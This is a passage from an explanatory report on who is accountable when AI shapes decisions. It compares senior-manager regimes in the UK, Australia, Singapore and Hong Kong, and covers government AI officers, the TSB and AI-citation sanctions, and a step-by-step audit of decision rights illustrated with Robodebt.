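In July, Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, an assessment that the FCA's board had commissioned, examined where the regime would come under strain. It sorts uses of AI by the role left to the person:

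| Level | Who does what | How the regime holds up |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | A person uses AI as a tool | Works |
| 2. Collaborator | A person and AI work together | Works |
| 3. Consultant | AI recommends, a person decides | Works, but may need people to challenge the AI effectively |
| 4. Approver | AI prepares, a person authorizes | Accountability is clear, oversight is harder |
| 5. Observer | AI acts within limits, a person monitors | Accountability is clear but harder to exercise, and control is hard to prove |

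Mills warns that at levels 4 and 5, a regulator may be unable to identify who was responsible in practice, or the responsible person may be unable to exercise meaningful control. None of the firms that responded wanted to change the accountability model, though many wanted clearer guidance on reasonable steps. According to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), the review did not recommend a new senior manager role.

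The table looks too optimistic about level 3. Participants in the résumé experiment were at that level, and under time pressure they mostly followed the software. Mills's argument is stronger if the question is only whether a senior manager, who can set the caseload and decide what reviewers see, can fairly answer for the arrangement. The same system can also operate at different levels. The grants office's software is at level 3 for the 200 applications the panel discusses and close to level 5 for the 800 that nobody opens.

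The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, collects examples of good and poor practice. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the examples create no new requirements. They cover AI that a firm builds, buys or receives embedded in another product. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA expects senior managers to understand and reduce AI risks in their own areas, and to seek expertise where they need it. This expectation covers what a manager should attend to, but not how much testing would be enough, which is what the committee had asked about.

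The FCA also found that some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who governed them. When problems appeared, staff had no clear way to escalate them, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability. These gaps could affect many firms. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) cites a survey by the FCA and the Bank of England that found 86% of firms now use AI.

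In November the FCA set out its expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Under these expectations, obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

The UK has therefore declined to create a separate AI role. The best argument for one is that its holder would see every system in the firm and notice when two interact. The best argument against is that the head of lending could then treat a bad lending model as the AI officer's problem. Under the current approach, responsibility for a single customer chatbot may be shared by the head of retail banking, who answers for how customers fare, the operations chief, who answers for technology, and the chief risk officer. Unless someone updates the firm's map of responsibilities when the chatbot arrives,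 this can recreate the problem of many hands that the regime was designed to end.

*Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the government's response to a consultation, confirms a target of cutting the regime's administrative burden by 50%. The government plans to repeal the detailed statutory provisions on statements of responsibilities, leave the requirements to regulators' rulebooks, and let firms appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator after doing their own checks. Some respondents warned that fewer senior roles could create gaps or overload the remaining senior managers. The changes need new legislation.

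### How Australia, Singapore and Hong Kong differ

Three other financial centers also ask firms to identify responsible individuals, but they attach different consequences to it.

| | UK | Australia | Singapore | Hong Kong (securities firms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Statute and binding rules | Statute | Guidelines | Regulator's circular, resting on licensing law |
| Regulator approves the person first? | Usually | No, the firm registers her | Not under the guidelines | Only for overall management and key business lines |
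| Documents | Statements, plus a map at banks, insurers and the largest other firms | Statements and a map at larger firms | Records of who is responsible for what | List of managers and organization chart |
| Main consequences for her | Fines and bans | Disqualification and loss of deferred bonus | None for breaching the guidelines alone | Discipline under existing securities law |

Australia's Financial Accountability Regime began with banks in March 2024 and reached insurers and pension trustees a year later. An accountable person must take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches of listed financial laws, much like a British senior manager. The law does not fine her directly for failing, but firms must defer at least 40% of a senior executive's variable pay, usually for four years, and reduce it if she breaches her duties. Unlike a fine, a pay reduction does not require a regulator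 to win a case, but the employer first decides whether she breached her duties and may prefer not to admit a failure.

Singapore's guidelines took effect in September 2021. They describe outcomes firms should achieve, such as clearly identifying the senior managers responsible for core functions. The regulator generally doesn't expect firms with fewer than 50 staff to follow the detailed advice. Breaking the guidelines is not an offense, though it can count against a firm when the regulator assesses its risks. In November 2025 the regulator proposed separate guidelines on AI risk that would give oversight to boards and senior management as a group.

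Hong Kong's securities regulator requires firms to name a "manager-in-charge" for each of eight core functions, including information technology. Naming an IT manager establishes who looks after the systems, but a business line usually decides what they are used for. Under the regulator's 2024 circular on generative AI, senior management remains responsible, and investment advice is a high-risk use in which a person should check the output.

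No arrangement in the table started with AI in mind, and each attaches AI to people who already had other duties.

### AI officers in government

Governments have been more willing to create a dedicated post. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which told federal agencies to keep or appoint a chief AI officer. The memorandum defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety. For those uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it, keep human oversight, and offer affected people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system.

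The chief AI officer can waive any of these safeguards in writing, for example if meeting one would seriously obstruct the agency's work, and must report the waiver to OMB. The same memorandum describes these officers as advocates for AI, so an officer whose success depends on adoption also decides when to waive protections. Under Fama and Jensen's separation of management from control, someone else would decide on waivers.

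"Principal basis" is also a narrower test than Colorado's, under which ranking or scoring can be enough. An agency could say its ranking was one factor among several, but officials who leave the bottom 800 cases unopened would struggle to name another factor.

Australia's federal AI policy shows why naming one accountable person for a whole agency may not be enough. From September 2024, agencies had to designate officials accountable for implementing the policy, but those officials were not necessarily responsible for what each AI system did. A revised version, in force since December 2025, adds an accountable owner for individual uses. While the agency's accountable official can report how many systems it runs, the owner should know why a particular system rejected someone.

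Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires more senior approval for systems with greater consequences. It covers systems that assist or replace an official's judgment, so a system is not exempt just because an official signs off on its decisions. The assistant deputy minister in charge of a program must complete an impact assessment, which sorts the system into one of four levels. The head of the department must approve the operation of a level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve that of a level IV system. At both levels, a person must make the final decision. Requiring senior approval forces a discussion before deployment, but it does not prevent the 108-second problem, because the official who makes each final decision could still be overloaded.

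Published evidence on compliance is thin and mostly concerns paperwork. The 2024 US inventory, compiled under an earlier memorandum, initially listed 227 uses that could affect rights or safety, and agencies had obtained extra time to apply the safeguards to most of them. In 2025, Australian researchers searched for the AI transparency statements of 224 federal agencies and found them for fewer than half, though some agencies were exempt. Neither finding shows whether an AI officer or accountable official ever stopped a system.

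### Competence, training, authority and support

The EU's AI Act focuses on the person nearer the decision. Under Article 26(2), an organization that uses a high-risk system must assign human oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The duty will bind employers and lenders once the postponed high-risk rules apply.

The four terms exclude some common arrangements. A junior officer who is not allowed to depart from the ranking lacks authority, and a senior doctor who has never learned how a risk score behaves lacks training. "Support" is the vaguest of the four, but it is the natural basis for arguing that overseers need enough time, which someone with 200 drafts to review in six hours does not have. Article 14 specifies what the overseer must be able to do, such as understand the system's limits, stay alert to the tendency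 to over-rely on it, disregard its output and stop it.

Unlike the UK regime, Article 26(2) requires no single name, no regulator's approval and no published map. Organizations that break it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The two rules could work well together in a bank that operates in both places. Article 26(2) gives the overseer a claim to be properly equipped, which protects her from becoming a moral crumple zone, and the UK regime identifies the senior manager responsible for equipping her and gives that manager a personal stake in doing so.

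### The fine at TSB

The closest UK precedent for AI bought from a supplier is a computer failure at the bank TSB that did not involve AI. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' records to a new platform that Sabis, a technology company in the same banking group, had built and would run. The data arrived intact, but the platform failed at once. Customers lost access to their accounts in branches, by phone and online, and TSB did not return to normal until December. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022.

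In April 2023 the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, who had been TSB's chief information officer, £81,620, after a 30% discount for settling. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure TSB managed and supervised the outsourcing properly. TSB had not formally reassessed Sabis's ability to do the job during the project. Before the switch, Abarca relied on a written assurance from Sabis about its readiness without obtaining enough evidence to support it. Parts of the assurance were statements of what Sabis expected to happen.

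The case shows that managers who rely on a supplier's knowledge are still responsible for finding out whether the supplier has it, though such reliance is a common excuse. A bank is in a similar position if it accepts an AI vendor's letter saying "our model has been tested for bias" without asking on whom, when and with what results.

The TSB case is less convincing as evidence that the regime reaches everyone who mattered. TSB's board approved the migration and its timetable, but Abarca is the only individual the regulators fined over it, and his penalty was about one six-hundredth of the bank's. He may have been the only senior manager who fell below the standard, but the person whose statement of responsibilities mentions IT is also the easiest to build a case against when IT fails, regardless of who set the deadline.

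Only a handful of senior managers received a published penalty in the regime's first decade. The best-known is Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, whom the FCA and PRA fined £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The fine was for his own behavior, not for the failure of something he oversaw.

A low case count, like a low override rate, is ambiguous. Managers may be taking more care, or regulators may find it too hard to prove that they aren't. Regulators can also act without a public case, since a firm may withdraw a candidate after a difficult approval interview. Still, few managers have been fined for any kind of failure, so a manager who fears a fine for an AI failure is worrying about something that has rarely happened.

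### Lawyers who signed invented cases

Courts provide a second test, with many more cases. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the law it relies on. Generative AI sometimes invents court decisions, and a signer can catch this by looking up each decision cited.

In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, Steven Schwartz wrote a filing using ChatGPT for research, and Peter LoDuca signed it without checking the citations. The opposing lawyers couldn't find the cited decisions, but the two men stood by them for weeks. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000 in total.

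Later courts have disagreed about who should be held responsible. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), one lawyer used AI to prepare an outline with false citations and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who put the material into a brief without knowing AI had produced it. The court-appointed official handling the dispute ordered the firms to pay about $31,100 and penalized no individual. Two months later, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama penalized three lawyers but not their firm. One of them had added unchecked ChatGPT citations to a colleague's draft, which the firm's policy prohibited. The judge publicly reprimanded him and two colleagues whose names were on the filings, and removed all three from the case. She reasoned that fines and embarrassment were not deterring lawyers, because there were still so many similar cases.

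The signers in these cases easily pass the four-question test for accountable people. They had the authority to refuse to file, access to legal databases, enough time to check (20 citations at two minutes each takes 40 minutes), and the ability to stop the filing. They also faced public humiliation and possible loss of their licenses, but they still signed. Personal accountability evidently does not guarantee a check, even when checking is quick and an opponent has every reason to expose a mistake.

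The cases don't show that sanctions have no effect. A database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin held several hundred rulings worldwide by the end of 2025, but many involved people without lawyers, and the number of filings written with AI was also growing. If lawyers' use of AI rose tenfold and invented citations rose fivefold, the rate would have halved. Nobody knows how many signers checked their citations because they had read about *Mata*.

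In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled on two cases with false citations, including one in which a solicitor had relied on his own client's research. The judges called for practical measures from people with leadership responsibilities in the profession and said that the court would ask at future hearings whether they had taken them. That is close to the reasonable-steps test for senior managers.

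### Does anyone behave differently?

In the PRA's 2020 evaluation of the UK regime, about 95% of survey respondents said the regime had a positive effect on individual behavior. However, they had reasons to tell their regulator this, and the survey had no comparison group of firms outside the regime. Practitioners' reports that managers now ask more questions before accepting a responsibility are plausible, but managers may ask out of care or to protect themselves.

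Historical evidence is stronger on cause and effect. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied New England bankers between 1867 and 1880, when new marital property laws protected the wealth a wife brought to a marriage from her husband's creditors. Only couples who married after the change benefited, so some bankers had more to lose than others for reasons unrelated to their banks. Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more, broke lending rules more often, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s. Personal exposure made bankers more careful, but these men ran small banks directly and stood to lose much of their household's wealth. A modern executive who faces a five-figure fine and oversees thousands of AI outputs has less to lose and less direct control.

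An experiment published in 2000 by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick is more relevant to people working with software. Students did simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Those who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from trusting the aid than those who had to account for something else or for nothing. So it matters what people answer for, and a panel that has to justify its speed may get faster without becoming more careful.

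Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reached a compatible conclusion in a 1999 review of research on accountability. People think more carefully when they know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cares how they reached the decision and whose views they don't know. If they know what the audience wants, they tend to supply it, and if they learn only afterwards that they must explain themselves, they defend what they did. An AI recommendation gives reviewers a strong hint about what their organization wants. Asking the panel chair in advance to explain a random sample of decisions to someone outside the office would come closer to the conditions that encourage careful thought than naming her after a scandal.

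Mills also argues for personal accountability on the grounds that a firm in a technological race may decide that fines are worth paying, whereas an individual can't pass a ban on to shareholders. That holds if bans are likely enough to worry about, which is doubtful given the case numbers.

### Objections, and how regulators answer them

The named person may become a scapegoat, as the idea of the moral crumple zone suggests, though the UK regime at least moves blame upward, toward people with budgets. Regulators answer that a breach alone does not prove a manager at fault, and that they must show she fell short. This protects her when she can find out what the software does. It protects her less at level 5 of the Mills table, where she may be unable to control the software or to show that she tried. At that level, it is fair to judge her on the decision she did control, which was to let the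 system run with so little supervision.

Defensive paperwork is harder to dismiss, because the reasonable-steps test favors people who have documents. Firms told the government that certificates under the regime had become a formality, and some reported thousands of individual assessments a year. In response, the Treasury wants to halve the burden, and the FCA warns firms against treating human oversight as box-ticking. But Mills wants firms to produce more evidence of how their controls work, and Skadden reads the review as favoring continuous monitoring over one-time checks. These aims are compatible only if the evidence comes from the work itself. A sample of unopened applications, with a record of what the office changed as a result, is better evidence than a signed declaration that the head of grants takes AI risk seriously, and it takes less time to read.

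An owner may also be one in name only. Many of the first US chief AI officers already had another senior post, such as chief information officer or chief data officer, and a chief financial officer who "owns" an agent may deal with it only twice a year. The UK has addressed this by having the regulator approve each senior manager, who has to explain her job to the regulator before she gets it. The government now plans to let firms' own checks replace the regulator's for some roles. This is reasonable for a routine internal move, but it gives up an independent check on whether the person understands what she is taking on. A simple substitute is to ask each owner what she changed, delayed or refused in the past year. If she has no examples, her system may be faultless, but she should be able to explain how she knows that.

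The regulators' replies are weakest on the question of what vendors know. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA has consistently said firms can't outsource responsibility to algorithms or technology suppliers. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the FCA also praises firms that manage suppliers closely enough to anticipate model updates. This makes the firm answerable to the customer but gives it no way to learn what the vendor knows. Mills concedes that firms and individuals stay accountable even when they don't fully control a model's behavior or changes to it.

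A large bank can bargain for test results and advance notice of updates, but a small adviser using a general-purpose model has to accept the standard terms. The Treasury Committee has proposed bringing major AI and cloud providers under the UK's Critical Third Parties Regime, which lets regulators oversee suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. This would help with outages more than with a single unfair refusal. It may be reasonable for the adviser not to use the model for decisions she can't check without the vendor's help.

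## How is an audit of decision rights carried out?

A responsibility chart or a statute names the person who should decide. An audit of decision rights takes a sample of real cases and checks whether that person settled them. It has seven steps:

1. List the types of consequential decision the organization makes.
2. Write down who officially makes each one.
3. Draw a sample of cases.
4. Trace each case backwards from its outcome.
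5. Interview the people who handled it.
6. Compare the official decider with the observed one.
7. Report the differences and how to repair them.

No professional body appears to have published exactly this sequence, but each step borrows from established audit or research practice.

### Two lists to write first

Few organizations can audit every decision at once. Lowenstein Sandler recommends starting with three to five high-risk points where AI influences decisions, and mapping those completely before adding more. The firm warns that companies that try to cover everything often do so superficially. It bases this on field observations, not on a comparison of audits.

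The auditor should list decisions by outcome ("refuse a grant", "end a grant early") instead of by software. A list of software would leave out decisions an officer makes with the help of a private chatbot.

The official version of who decides what comes from job descriptions, policies, charts and letters, and these sources may disagree. At the grants office, the policy might give every refusal to the panel while another document lets the head of grants refuse ineligible applicants. The 800 unopened applications were eligible, so on paper only the panel could refuse them. The director should settle on one version before anyone looks at cases. Otherwise a manager who dislikes the findings can adjust the official version to match them.

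### Drawing the sample

The auditor should draw cases from the list of letters sent, because a sample from the panel's files would leave out the 800 applications that nobody opened.

Suppose the auditor examines 60 random cases and finds none in which a reviewer departed from the AI output. The true rate of departures may still be above zero. If reviewers depart from the output in a share *p* of all cases, the chance that 60 cases contain no departure is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The auditor looks for the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

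```
(1 − p)^60 = 0.05,   which gives p ≈ 0.049
```

If an audit finds no departures in 60 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. This estimate uses the rule of three, which puts the limit at about 3/*n* when *n* cases show no departures. In an organization that makes 20,000 decisions a year, a 5% rate would mean about 1,000 departures. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 cases with no departures.

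The rule works for anything the auditor looks for and doesn't find, such as a refusal that nobody read. It assumes a random sample from a much larger set of cases. If the 60 came from the panel's 200 cases, the limit would be lower, at eight departures, or 4%.

A simple random sample of 60 from all 1,000 applications would contain only about 12 that the panel saw. Finding no departures among 12 leaves a rate of up to 22% possible. The auditor should therefore sample each group separately and take more cases, or all of them, where the stakes are high:

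| Group | Cases | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Unopened, from charities that depend on the office for most of their income | 40 | 40 |
| Unopened, all others | 760 | 60 |
| Refused by the panel, as the draft recommended | 90 | 30 |
| Refused by the panel, against the draft | 10 | 10 |
| Funded | 100 | 30 |

The auditor then has to weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose panel members opened the application itself in 12 of the 30 funded cases, 6 of the 30 refusals that followed the draft, all 10 reversals, and none of the other 100 sampled cases. They opened 28 of the 170 sampled applications, or 16%. Weighted by group size, the estimate is about 68 of all 1,000 applications, or 7%.

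### Tracing a case backwards

The auditor starts with the letter and works back one step at a time, using provenance records and event logs where they exist. At each step she asks who or what produced the result, what information went into it, and whether anyone could have changed it.

The auditor may find that no single person or system decided the case. In the page 31 refusal, for example, the panel chose the rule and the software supplied the false fact, so she should record both. For the application that came 640th, she would trace the outcome from the signed list back to the ranking, and then to the unreadable budget. The last people to influence that outcome were those who set the cut-off and introduced the software that misread the scan.

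For each step, she also notes whether her evidence is a log entry, a document, someone's memory or her own inference. Some of the evidence will be on paper. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 47% of respondents said their organizations kept some records by hand, and 16% said their organizations had found problems in their records, such as missing details. If there isn't enough evidence to reach a conclusion, "undetermined" is a legitimate finding.

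### What to ask the people involved

The documents show what reached a reviewer's screen but not what she noticed or thought she was allowed to do. The interviewer can ask about one particular case:

- What did you see when you decided this?
- What else could you have done?
- What would you have needed in order to refuse the recommendation?
- What happened the last time you refused one?

People are likely to answer yes to a general question such as "Do you check the applications?" The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed a more reliable approach, the critical decision method, with firefighters in the 1980s. The interviewer takes someone through one real incident several times, asking for more detail each time.

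An auditor can ask a grants officer what she would have needed in order to reject one of the software's drafts. She might answer that she would have needed ten more minutes and a reason her manager would accept, and that her manager returned the last draft she rejected with a note asking her to reconsider. That note may explain a low override rate better than the quality of the software does. If she can't remember ever rejecting a draft, the auditor can look for cases in which she should have.

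The auditor should interview people separately, starting with front-line staff before their managers. Each person should give an account from memory before seeing the log, because people tend to fit their recollections to a record in front of them.

### Planting errors

An auditor can also test reviewers directly by giving them cases with known mistakes. Airport security agencies do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. The ICO's 2020 draft guidance on auditing AI suggested testing human reviewers through "mystery shopping", which uses misleading data that should lead them to disagree with the system. Allegheny County's faulty risk scores created a similar test by accident.

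If the grants office plants 20 false claims in drafts and the panel catches six, the catch rate is 30%, though with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 54%. The result may also overstate the panel's normal catch rate, because reviewers become more alert when they see mistakes more often than usual.

The test has ethical limits because it could harm applicants and staff. A false claim in a real applicant's draft could lose her a grant, so the office should use invented applications or correct every planted error before the decision takes effect. If an invented application ranks in the top 200, it pushes a real applicant down to 201st, and the office has to add a place to make up for it. Staff should know that tests happen, though not when, and managers should not use the results to discipline individuals. In an emergency service, a planted case could delay a real one,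 so such tests belong in training exercises.

### The official and observed deciders

These are invented findings for a version of the grants office in which officers edit the drafts:

| Step | Official decider | Observed decider | Evidence | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the ranking criteria | Head of grants | The vendor | Weights match the vendor's defaults; nobody recalls discussing them | Head of grants approves the weights in writing |
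| Set the cut-off at 200 | Head of grants | Head of grants | Emails compare the number with available reading time | None |
| Refuse the 800 | Panel | AI system, within the cut-off | One signature; no application opened | Read a sample from below the cut-off; correct the policy and the letter |
| Establish the facts | Grants officers | Mostly the AI system | Officers changed only the wording in 52 of 70 sampled drafts | Drafts cite pages; officers check the citations |
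| Decide the 200 | Panel | Panel in some cases, AI draft in others | Members opened about a third of applications; interviews | Shorten the list or add readers |
| Accept a new model | Head of IT | The vendor | Version changed mid-round without notice | Contract requires notice and a right to delay |
| Hear appeals | Head of grants | Head of grants | Appeal files | Move appeals to the director |

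The cut-off needs no repair because the right person decided it. In the appeals row, practice matches the chart, but the chart itself contains a conflict of interest. The repair in the third row includes changing the policy, because the panel could never read 800 more applications.

The audit report should go to someone other than the officials it covers, and the people it names should be able to reply before it is final.

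### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how far this kind of reconstruction can go with ample money and legal powers. From 2015, the government used an automated process, based on a fixed calculation rather than AI, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with the income she had reported each fortnight. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight she claimed. If she could not show otherwise, she received a demand for repayment. In 2019 the government's top legal adviser found that aspects of the averaging did not comply with the law.

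Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that could compel witnesses and documents, began in August 2022. It received more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours. Its budget was about A$30 million, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The inquiry referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which questioned all six again, along with 33 other witnesses. The agency's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found corrupt conduct by two of the six and cleared the other four.

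Comparing successive documents showed how the scheme won approval. In February 2015, a briefing paper signed by the social services minister, Scott Morrison, raised the need for a change in the law. By March, the proposal that went to a Cabinet committee did not mention averaging and stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager in the department that ran the scheme, had removed the reference and intentionally misled officials in the welfare policy department. The Cabinet committee, which held the decision right, relied on a premise that an official had altered.

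The inquiries found it much harder to establish who had given an unwritten instruction. The Royal Commission concluded that Kathryn Campbell, who headed Withnell's department, had stopped staff from obtaining legal advice in January 2017, partly because the work seemed to end when she came back from leave. The National Anti-Corruption Commission put the emails in order and found that lawyers had kept exchanging drafts for three days after her return. It found no direct evidence that she had given an order, and thought the work had most likely stopped because of a later decision by Malisa Golightly, one of her deputies. Golightly had written that she was unsure whether she wanted to "scare the horses" by asking outside lawyers. Any audit that relies on time stamps risks mistaking a coincidence in timing for an order in this way.

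Somebody also told the consulting firm PwC not to deliver its nearly finished report on the scheme. PwC produced no document recording the instruction. Its staff either could not remember who had passed it on or were repeating what a colleague had told them, and the investigators gave that second-hand testimony no weight. They concluded that Golightly had "more likely than not" given the instruction. She had died before the inquiries began. An auditor should be cautious about a finding against the one participant who can't reply, although the investigators gave several reasons for it, including that she managed the contract.

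Even when the documents are complete, people can disagree about responsibility. The Royal Commission thought Morrison should have asked why the need for a new law had disappeared. The anti-corruption investigators thought he could reasonably rely on his department, since this was one of 51 proposals in a single submission and ministers worked mainly from summaries. The two inquiries agreed on what the papers contained but disagreed about how much the formal decider should have checked. Auditors can report that a minister saw only a summary, but someone still has to choose the standard for judging him.

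### Who should audit

An auditor needs to be independent of the people under audit and to search the systems herself instead of relying on the files that managers choose to send. Australia's Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, examined Robodebt in 2017 and concluded that it was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a senior official in the policy department, had intentionally misled the investigation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended a legal duty on departments to assist the Ombudsman and stronger powers for the Ombudsman to obtain information.

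One weakness of hired reviewers is that the client can decide it doesn't want the result in writing, as PwC's unfinished report suggests. The minister did receive PwC's findings as a presentation, which the investigators considered as critical as the report. A contract can keep the client from dropping the written report by requiring the firm to deliver it to the board.

A large organization's internal auditors may be a reasonable choice to carry out the audit if they report to the board. Under professional auditing standards, an auditor's objectivity is presumed to be impaired if, within the previous year, she was responsible for the activity being audited. The team also needs someone who knows the work, such as a former panel member from another funder, because someone without that experience may not recognize a poor reason for refusing a grant.

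Vendors can limit any auditor's access. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 39% of respondents said other businesses were involved in operating their algorithmic systems. The office's contract should give auditors the version history, the settings, the logs for sampled cases and a copy of the system to test. If the vendor refuses, the auditor can still submit pairs of invented applications that differ in one respect, such as whether the budget is typed or scanned, and compare their ranks. This test would expose the fault behind the 640th place without revealing the vendor's code.

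### What auditors and regulators advise

In 2020 the national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK published a white paper on auditing machine learning. The US Government Accountability Office published a framework in 2021 that covers governance, data, performance and monitoring. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by the Dutch government and found that only three met all of the court's basic requirements. The Institute of Internal Auditors updated its AI framework in 2024.

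This guidance mostly concerns whether an organization has assigned responsibility, controlled its data and tested its system. The grants office could do all of that and still have the software decide most cases. The ICO has addressed who decides more directly, warning about reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Australia consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions, and that departments make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

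### Cost and repetition

An audit of the grants office would cost far less than a public inquiry. Tracing would take 95 hours if each of the 100 unopened applications in the sample took 15 minutes and each of the 70 that the panel saw took an hour. Twelve 90-minute interviews would add 18 hours, and planning and writing might add another 40, for a total of about 150 hours, or roughly four weeks of one person's time. A smaller office could examine only the unopened applications and the panel's refusals. Missing records would quickly lengthen the audit, because the auditor would have to replace each with interviews.

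The office doesn't need to repeat the whole audit every time something changes. It can keep a fixed set of 200 past applications, including some with scanned budgets, and run them through each new version of the software. If 30 of them cross the cut-off, the auditor can trace those 30. The vendor should not see the set, since it could tune the software to pass.

This test would miss a change that affects only the threshold. If the office moves the cut-off from 200 to 150, every application keeps its rank, but 50 applicants who would have gone to the panel now go on the signed list. A cut in the panel's hours can also shift control without any change to the software. Either change should prompt a new sample from the affected group. Lowenstein Sandler expects organizations to discover new places where AI decides once they start monitoring, so the list of decision types also needs regular revision.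 A yearly audit would suit the grants office, which runs in rounds. A lender whose vendor updates its model every month would need to sample continuously.
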